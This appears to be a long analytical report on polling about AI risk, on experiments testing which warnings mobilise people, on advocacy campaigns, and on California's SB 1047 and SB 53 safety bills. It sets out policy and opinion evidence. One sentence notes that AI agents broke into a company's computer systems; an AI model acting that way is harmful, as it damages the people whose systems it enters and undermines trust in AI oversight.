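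A securitising actor also claims that a threat is urgent, and none of these answers measures urgency. The Argument's poll shows how many voters both thought extinction likely and treated AI as a priority. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely. Only about 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who gave it that priority must have had other reasons.

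The voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher may think it is far off, or doubt that politicians can prevent it, as many Americans in the 1980s doubted that politicians could prevent nuclear war. Some may have chosen "likely" without much thought. Whatever their reasons, they have not accepted the claim of urgency that the 1998 theory describes.

The AP-NORC question about speed fits the table badly because a person can think AI is developing too fast without thinking that it threatens anyone's survival or that the government should act. The people the Associated Press interviewed included a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks and a teacher who feared for children.

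Polls that ask Americans whether AI is advancing too quickly get fairly similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought so in February, while 16% were not sure. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

### Has fear of losing control fallen?

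Writers disagree about whether public concern about losing control of AI is steady or falling, and both sides cite the same survey. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take AI more seriously, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the survey as evidence that this concern is holding steady at around 60%, while others cite it as evidence of a fall from 67% to 36% in two years.

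A single survey cannot show a trend, so that survey alone cannot support either claim. Trippenbach and colleagues take their earlier figure from a 2023 British government survey. The comparison would be reliable only if similar groups of people had answered the same question in both surveys.

The Reuters/Ipsos polls are better evidence for the United States, because the same partnership put similar statements to Americans over more than three years.

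- In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).
- In August 2025, 58% feared that AI could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed. These figures come from Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity*, which appears to describe the Reuters/Ipsos poll of that month.
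- In October 2026 the figure was 62% of registered voters, which Reuters describes as roughly the same share of voters as in August 2025.

The wording changed after 2023, and the last figure covers voters instead of all adults, so differences of a few points mean little. A fall of nearly half would still be obvious, and the figures show no such fall. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) is consistent with this. It reports that in August 2025, two months after Seismic's survey, 67% of Americans expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would be unable to control.

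The claim that concern in the United States has held steady near 60% is therefore about right. Concern could still have fallen in Europe. But if Americans stayed at 60% while the average for Seismic's five countries dropped to 36%, the other four countries would have to average 30%. That is possible, but the two percentages alone don't establish it. The drop could also reflect a change of question, for example if the earlier figure counted everyone who was at all concerned and the later one counted only people who were very concerned. Until someone shows that the questions and samples matched in both years, the fall from 67% to 36% is not safe to repeat.

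Pollsters can avoid this problem by repeating their questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys that used the same core questions, in February–March and June–July 2026, with about 1,300 American adults in each.

General attitudes to AI have changed more than the Reuters/Ipsos figures on humanity's future. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. That survey covered topics such as businesses' use of AI and its effect on jobs. People can come to dislike AI at work without changing their minds about extinction, so a poll about one is a poor guide to opinion on the other.

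### Opinion in other countries

Australians have become more worried about AI. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked whether the potential benefits of AI outweigh its potential risks to society, or the reverse. The share who said the risks were greater rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. Lowy reports the same question for both years, so this is good evidence of a change, but respondents could have taken "risks to society" to mean fraud or unemployment as easily as extinction.

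*How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that Americans, Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were among the most worried about AI. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly optimistic, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*.

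Young people in China are much less alarmed about AI than those in the United States. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that 40% of Generation Z in the United States call the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with about 13% in China. Some Chinese respondents may be guarded with pollsters, but if the difference is real, China's government would be under little pressure from the young to join an agreement between the great powers. In India, 40% of Generation Z also call the dangers very serious, so worry is not confined to rich countries.

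### Which measures do people back?

Quinnipiac asked Americans how fast companies should develop powerful AI systems. Thirty per cent wanted a pause until the systems' safety could be assessed, 47% wanted slower development for the same reason, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster. People who want a pause would presumably prefer slower development to the current pace, which would put support for slowing down at 77%. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the same result as most Americans not choosing a pause, or as more than three-quarters wanting to restrain AI.

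These answers show support for slowing AI development, but not for any particular method. A government could do it by licensing large training projects, limiting the number of chips a company may use, or refusing permission for data centres.

Safety standards get more support than any change in the pace of AI development. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to comply with independent safety standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. In the same survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

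The public agrees much less about who should write the rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters in a Fox News poll favoured caution but could not agree on who should regulate AI. In another Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

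Political parties are hardly more trusted on AI. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on the subject. Such a voter may want a law and still oppose the next bill because of who wrote it. If she expects both parties to handle AI badly, she may also have no obvious way to vote for a law.

Many voters blame the federal government for doing too little about AI risk. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of respondents, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. This blame is stronger evidence than worry alone that voters want action.

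### Support that costs nothing

Survey respondents can support a measure without having to pay higher prices, give up a product they like or accept that another country may take the lead in AI. Many people also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which inflates support for almost any reasonable-sounding proposal. And respondents can ask for a guaranteed off switch whether or not engineers know how to build one.

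Pollsters can reduce this problem by stating a trade-off. El Balad reports that Quinnipiac's respondents supported safety standards even if the standards slowed AI development. But this is a mild drawback, since most of those respondents wanted slower development anyway. The Fox News poll offered a choice between developing AI carefully and advancing quickly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Although that question mentions a rival, few people will say they are against being careful.

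Voters can also hold aims that may conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should have priority over staying ahead in innovation, while 69% said it was important to keep competing with China. These aims are compatible if safety rules barely affect American companies, but they conflict if a rule would hold those companies back for a year while Chinese ones caught up. A legislator would need to know how many of the 81% would still choose safety in that case, which she can't infer from their answer to the general question.

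The Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that support can shrink when a measure becomes more specific. While 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, only 69% and 43% supported limits on building data centres. The comparison is imperfect because some people may want rules for AI models without objecting to data centres. Still, a politician who promised "stricter regulation" and then proposed these limits would lose the support of part of her audience.

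### Who paid for the poll?

Many polls on AI come from organisations that want a particular answer, and a sponsor can choose the questions and publish only the answers it likes. The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent, but it has campaigned for AI regulation. After the November elections, the campaign group Climate Power publicised an exit poll showing Democrats with a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centres (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026).

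Polls commissioned by interested sponsors can still be accurate. Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake in AI regulation, also found very high support for safety rules. A result is more believable, too, when it goes against the sponsor's interest. In September 2026, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among the 13 issues they were asked about, which was probably not the result the organisation wanted.

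The influence of wording is easiest to see in polling on SB 1047, the California safety-testing bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Supporters and opponents of the bill commissioned rival polls of Californians.

| | AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | California Chamber of Commerce, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the bill | For | Against |
| What the question described | Safety tests, and liability if a developer had not taken proper precautions and its model caused a catastrophe | A new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and a warning that companies might leave California |
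| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Opposition | 20% | 46% |

Most respondents probably knew little about the bill and were judging the description they had just read. The Chamber's question was misleading about startups, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The institute's question was closer to the bill's contents but left out its possible drawbacks. In a referendum on the bill, voters would have heard both descriptions many times, and neither poll shows which they would have found more convincing.

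Even the institute's 59% was well below the support that safety rules often get when pollsters describe them in general terms. Background checks for gun buyers likewise did worse in referendums than in polls. An AI bill might not lose as much support, but a legislator has good reason to treat 86% as an upper limit.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

Legislators cannot tell from polls on support how many people would base their vote on the issue. Seismic asked people in its five countries about the most important problems, without prompting them to think about AI. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to Trippenbach and colleagues.

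Concern was much higher when Seismic asked about AI directly. Sixty per cent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a problem in itself. On their reading, poorer people are more likely to think these changes work against them.

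American polls from 2026 fit this reading. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues early that year but had risen faster than any other. In the September poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last of 13 issues, after AI agents had broken into a company's computer systems that summer.

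AI was still near the bottom of the issues that drove Americans' votes in the midterm elections of 3 November. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, who called AI "literally the bottom option at one percent". So Seismic's finding about salience held in the United States for AI as a general issue. However, the surveys used different lists and methods, so their rankings cannot show whether salience rose or fell.

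Data centres seem to have mattered much more. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

This does not necessarily contradict Cygnal's 1%. A voter can call several issues crucial but may well name the economy when asked which one decided her vote. Suppose 100 voters all consider the economy most important, and 56 of them also call data centres a major factor. Data centres would score zero if voters had to pick one issue, but 56% if they were asked about data centres alone. The NBC figure may exaggerate the importance of data centres, because it is easy to agree that an issue matters when asked only about that issue. The Cygnal figure misses voters for whom AI was a strong second or third.

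Local votes provide evidence that does not depend on a pollster's question. Mills reports 41 local ballot contests over data centres, and the side opposing development won all but one. Unlike in the gun referendums, support showed no sign of collapsing once voters faced a real measure. But these contests probably took place where opposition was already strong, so they are weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

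They are also little evidence of fear of extinction. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed building data centres in their own community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

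Opponents of data centres were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers suggest that the issue helped the Democrats win. That may be true, but people who already disliked the Trump administration could also have turned against data centres because the president championed them.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek discussion that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. A politician could answer much of the opposition to data centres by refusing planning permission or making developers pay for their own power, but neither step would require a company to test a model before releasing it.

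## Do warnings about AI lead people and legislators to act?

People who worry about AI and want rules for it may still do nothing, so campaigners want to know which warnings lead to action. Most researchers have studied what people believe after a warning, or which policies they say they support, because surveys can measure both cheaply. Fewer have checked whether people sign a petition, and evidence that a warning changed a legislator's vote is even harder to find.

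### From opinion to signature

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied both opinion and action. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read nothing, while the others read a short statement about AI and automation attributed to an invented politician. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

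In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed these figures.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

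The pessimistic statement made people more supportive of intervention in general but had little effect on which remedy they favoured. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and by similar amounts, whichever statement people read, including the optimistic one. The exception was a robot tax, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

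The paper's subtitle claims that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which is true of the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, had no clear effect in either direction. A campaigner could fairly conclude that this warning did not make people more willing to sign, but not that it made them less willing.

About 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. This gap is partly due to the survey company, which allowed a link to the petitions only at the end of the questionnaire, when many people had presumably lost interest. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so their results on the three statements concern only intentions, which may be a poor guide to whether people act.

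About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed. These events may have drawn attention away from a few paragraphs about AI, although a real campaign would also have to compete with other news.

Persuasion can produce action in other circumstances. In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI models raised the share who signed real petitions on various causes by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes correlated with effects on behaviour, so a message that changes opinions in a survey may not persuade people to sign a petition.

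### Which harms move people most?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners have been using the wrong warning. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did worse. Extinction came last overall, and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups.

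This method ranks the messages clearly because participants cannot call every one compelling, but it measures each message only against the others. If jobs messages would bring 2% of people to a protest and extinction messages 1%, the ranking could look the same as if the figures were 40% and 20%. Nobody in the test had to sign or attend anything, although Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as a way to find out what would make people act. In their focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely saw a political remedy and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

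The paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction work poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they encounter one. They also underestimate exponential growth. Few people would guess that something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Finally, people engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

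The message test did not examine any of these explanations. A low score is consistent with all three, but also with the simpler possibility that people think extinction is unlikely. McGillen's experiments, in which dread of death had no effect on people's attitudes to security threats, count somewhat against the first explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They reply that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was not remote from their experience. That is plausible, but it means the theory can explain a frightening message's success as easily as its failure.

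Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they could benefit if funders paid for campaigns about everyday harms. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to come last.

A British trial supports their ranking of extinction but not of jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores show the order of the harms, not the share of people who would act. Environmental harm was not among the six themes in the American test, so it could not have ranked first there.

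More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in the study by Battiston and colleagues. The two studies differed in their petitions, countries and procedures, so the gap is weak evidence about the effects of the messages. The British figure also covers everyone in the trial, so it is not enough to establish that people who had read about the environment signed more often than those who had read about extinction.

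The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), which also describes Social Change Lab's research, reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern and infers that it is the most likely to prompt protest. That inference is wrong if environmental harm ranked highest for willingness to act, since people may worry most about AI-enabled warfare but be more willing to do something about a data centre.

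In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that campaigners could use immediately and named the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. Nothing suggests that the lab's aims or funding influenced the result on environmental harm, and it registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Still, an independent group should repeat the trial before campaigners build a strategy on it.

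In the same trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Evidence from social media is more mixed. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analysed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Expressions of outrage predicted how widely the petitions spread, but not how many signatures they received. Angry people may share a petition with others who glance at it but don't sign.

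Campaigners' opponents can also appeal to the public. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans different accounts of AI's effect on the environment. A favourable account made people more optimistic and reduced their support for regulation. Environmental harm may be a good issue for recruiting supporters, but AI companies can respond with claims about cleaner energy or better climate models.

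### Can a talk about extinction change minds?

Warnings of extinction seem to persuade some people when a speaker has an hour to explain them. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

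About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them, but ten people are too few to show a pattern.

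The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already more worried than the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Soares also helped to report on the effect of his own talk. The survey measured beliefs and priorities only on the night, so it cannot show whether any change in belief lasted or whether anyone wrote to a member of Congress the next week.

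The newcomers' answers are a small piece of evidence against the idea that people shut out any talk of mass death. They may have needed more explanation than a slogan gives. An advertisement or placard can't provide a 35-minute conversation, so warnings about extinction could persuade a lecture audience but have no effect on people who see them on a billboard.

Critics also worry that dramatic warnings about the future distract people from harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in April 2025. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's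 benefits.

In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. Reading about extinction therefore does not seem to make people worry less about present problems. This is good evidence about the public's short-term concern, but the study did not test whether people would act on either concern, or how months of such headlines would affect them.

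### Does extinction talk serve the industry?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, argues that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares them with the tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives do something new by pointing to an enormous future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of the technology can control it.

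His case rests mainly on the order of events. In 2021, a European Commission document on AI risks did not mention societal collapse. In March 2023, Elon Musk and several other executives demanded a pause on new language models, but none paused. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

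The Zurich experiments don't refute him, because they tested the public and he is mainly writing about politicians. The point Bareis and colleagues made about legislators' limited attention therefore still stands. A committee that has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on extinction has six left for everything else. The experiments also didn't test whether talk of extinction leads politicians to trust companies to regulate themselves.

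Kayser-Bril's sequence of events does not establish his conclusion either. Von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law because she feared that European companies would fall behind, whatever she believed about extinction. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives probably saw that the story worked and used it, without any secret plan. The warning has also not always served companies' interests. After its statement on extinction, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, which the California Chamber of Commerce opposed.

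Researchers could test his claim by counting hearings, questions and amendments about discrimination before and after the 2023 extinction warnings. If these fell while sessions on extinction rose, his case would be stronger, but researchers would still need to rule out other causes.

### What moves a legislator?

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports the best experiment on legislators, though the study is old by the standards of AI. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and a control group received only general information about the think tank. They then measured engagement, such as whether anyone clicked a link or signed up for a webinar.

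Stories worked as well as expert information, and both did better than the control email. Campaigners may therefore not need technical arguments to get legislators' attention on a technical subject. But a click shows interest at most, and aides probably made some of the clicks. The emails dealt with the economic and ethical sides of AI, and most legislators had heard much less about AI when they were sent, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The results therefore cannot show how a legislator would respond to a warning about extinction today.

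Newer evidence comes mostly from campaigners. ControlAI, a group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, says that a team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The Contentious Politics of AI Network noted in early 2026 that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI had also appeared before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

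The number of supporters is the most trustworthy part of ControlAI's account, because politicians who take a public position can be asked about it. It is much harder to know whether the briefings changed their minds. Politicians who agree to meet a campaign group are probably more interested in its subject than those who ignore the invitation, and some might have signed the same statement without a briefing. ControlAI also has a reason to publicise its successes, since donors and other politicians are more likely to support a campaign that appears to be winning.

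Suppose ControlAI invited 300 politicians to briefings, 100 accepted and 40 of those then signed its statement. If 30 of the 40 already agreed with the statement, the briefings persuaded only ten politicians, even though 40% of those briefed signed. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by choosing half of a list of politicians at random, briefing that half first, and comparing the two halves' signatures, parliamentary questions and votes a few months later.

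In Balzacq's terms, a parliamentarian who signs a statement has given only moral support, even though she belongs to a body that can give formal support. She has risked little, and may vote differently when a bill has drawbacks and her party leaders oppose it. Even if all hundred signatories sat in the House of Commons, they would be far short of a majority of its 650 members. ControlAI's results suggest that raising extinction works better in a private meeting than in a message test. Legislators can ask questions, and they have staff to check the answers.

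### Everyday harms, extinction or a coalition?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with AI's effects on jobs and children, and expect this attention to create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, lead with the risk of extinction. A third group of activists wants to unite people with different fears in one movement.

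Crowd sizes are weak evidence of which warnings about AI lead people to act, though campaigners sometimes rely on them. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026 that PauseAI helped to organise, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition takes less effort than marching. The march was also a poor test of the extinction message. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organisers say that half the marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. They regard the march as a success for coalition building.

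*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI politics, makes the fullest case for such a coalition. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, argues that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that organised groups will decide what the law contains. He says the law will leave out the risk of extinction if people who fear it are not among those groups. He thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres share a deeper complaint that a few unaccountable investors and executives hold too much power.

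The policy commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement about AI. He fears that a movement that takes up every grievance will abandon the issue of extinction, because the demands that attract the most supporters, such as a moratorium on data centres, are not the ones that make advanced AI safer. He believes that people who work on extinction risk have two main advantages, their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that they could lose both if the movement is badly run.

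Something like this happened on a small scale when the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. The article argues that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence. It points to the man police arrested in April 2026 after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, but one attack cannot show that a broader movement would have prevented it.

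The easiest way to judge Leicht's objection is to look at what narrow campaigns have won. An essay in Waging Nonviolence (2025), a magazine about protest, credits anger over Robert Williams's arrest for bans on facial recognition in cities such as San Francisco. This is wrong about San Francisco, which passed its ban in 2019, before Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020. But the ban fits the essay's larger point that victories over particular AI harms have remained local and separate. It restricts one technology in one city, and a developer of advanced AI could comply without changing how it trains its models.

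Britain's Online Safety Act is a better case for the optimists, because a law that began with one harm grew to cover others. Many people supported it because of the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm online, but it gave a regulator powers over many other kinds of content. In early 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people, the government said it would extend the act to cover AI chatbots. But the act still deals mainly with what reaches users, and does not require developers to show that they can control their models.

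In 2025 California passed one law on AI companion chatbots and another that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. That both passed counts against the fear that legislators will pass one popular measure and consider AI dealt with. But the chatbot law did not include the requirement on catastrophic risks, so people worried about those risks needed a separate bill.

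The wording of a bill probably matters more than the harm that inspired it. An age limit for chatbots would do nothing about loss of control. A duty to report serious incidents could help with both child safety and loss of control if "serious incident" includes a model escaping its developer's restrictions as well as one harming a child. A coalition could insist on this broader definition from the start, but some members would have to work on a clause that did not concern them.

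It is uncertain whether people recruited through one harm would act on another, because none of these experiments tested this. A researcher could ask residents who had signed a petition against a data centre to sign a second one for safety tests on advanced models, and make the same request of neighbours who had never been asked about the data centre. If the first group signed more often, the case for starting with everyday harms would be much stronger.

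## Where has concern about AI become binding law?

By early December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had each passed a law on the most serious risks from advanced AI, with penalties for developers who break it, but the United States Congress had not. California provides the best comparison because its legislature passed two bills about the same danger a year apart, and the same governor vetoed the first and signed the second.

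### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for members about to vote on the bill, begins with a quotation from AI company employees who feared a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

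The bill covered only the most expensive models. According to the official digest of the final version, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces, it imposed these duties:

- Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and had to write a safety and security protocol.
- The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- From 2026, an outside auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year.
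- The developer had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue.
- Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to ask whether the customer meant to do so.

The bill also protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the regulations.

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists every vote on the bill. Nobody opposed it in its three Senate committees, and the full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 in May. The three Assembly committees approved it by 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. (Engadget gave the Assembly vote as 41–9, probably because some members had not yet added their votes.) Seven Democrats voted no and two Republicans voted yes in the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly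 Journal* (2024), so the vote did not split strictly along party lines.

Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine in about three months, even though amendments had softened it in the meantime. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) mentions that the first version included penalties for perjury. Legislators also adopted the legal standard of "reasonable care", which developers already owed to people their products might injure.

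Companies lobbied hard over the same months. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Opponents argued that the bill rested on alarmist fantasies, would drive away business, and would hurt small developers who build on models that larger companies release openly. They also argued that national security was the federal government's responsibility. Supporters replied that most large developers had already promised to test their models, so the bill would only require them to do what they had promised.

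Experts disagreed too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The vote count doesn't show whether a senator who changed her mind that summer was responding to donors, to Li, or to the text of the bill.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he accepted in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the danger was real. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols with severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. In Balzacq's terms, he gave the bill's cause moral support but refused the formal support that only he could give.

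He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. A small specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic uses, regardless of whether anyone had deployed them somewhere risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

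The first two complaints were that the bill was too narrow and that it was too strict. Someone could hold both views, but a legislator trying to satisfy Newsom would have had to cover more models while loosening the requirements for many of them. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, did not believe that Newsom really found it too narrow, as *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* explains. Earlier that month Newsom had told a conference run by the software company Salesforce that the bill would have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*.

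Legislators could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In the final votes on the bill, 30 senators supported it, more than the 27 needed for an override, but only 48 Assembly members did, six short of the 54 needed. The legislature did not override the veto, and no California legislature had overridden one for more than four decades.

### What Newsom signed a year later

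On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state design better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The researchers, who included Li, recommended in their final report in June 2025 that developers disclose more about safety and report incidents. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along similar lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

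| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and show it to the Attorney General | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
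| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that does harm | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million.

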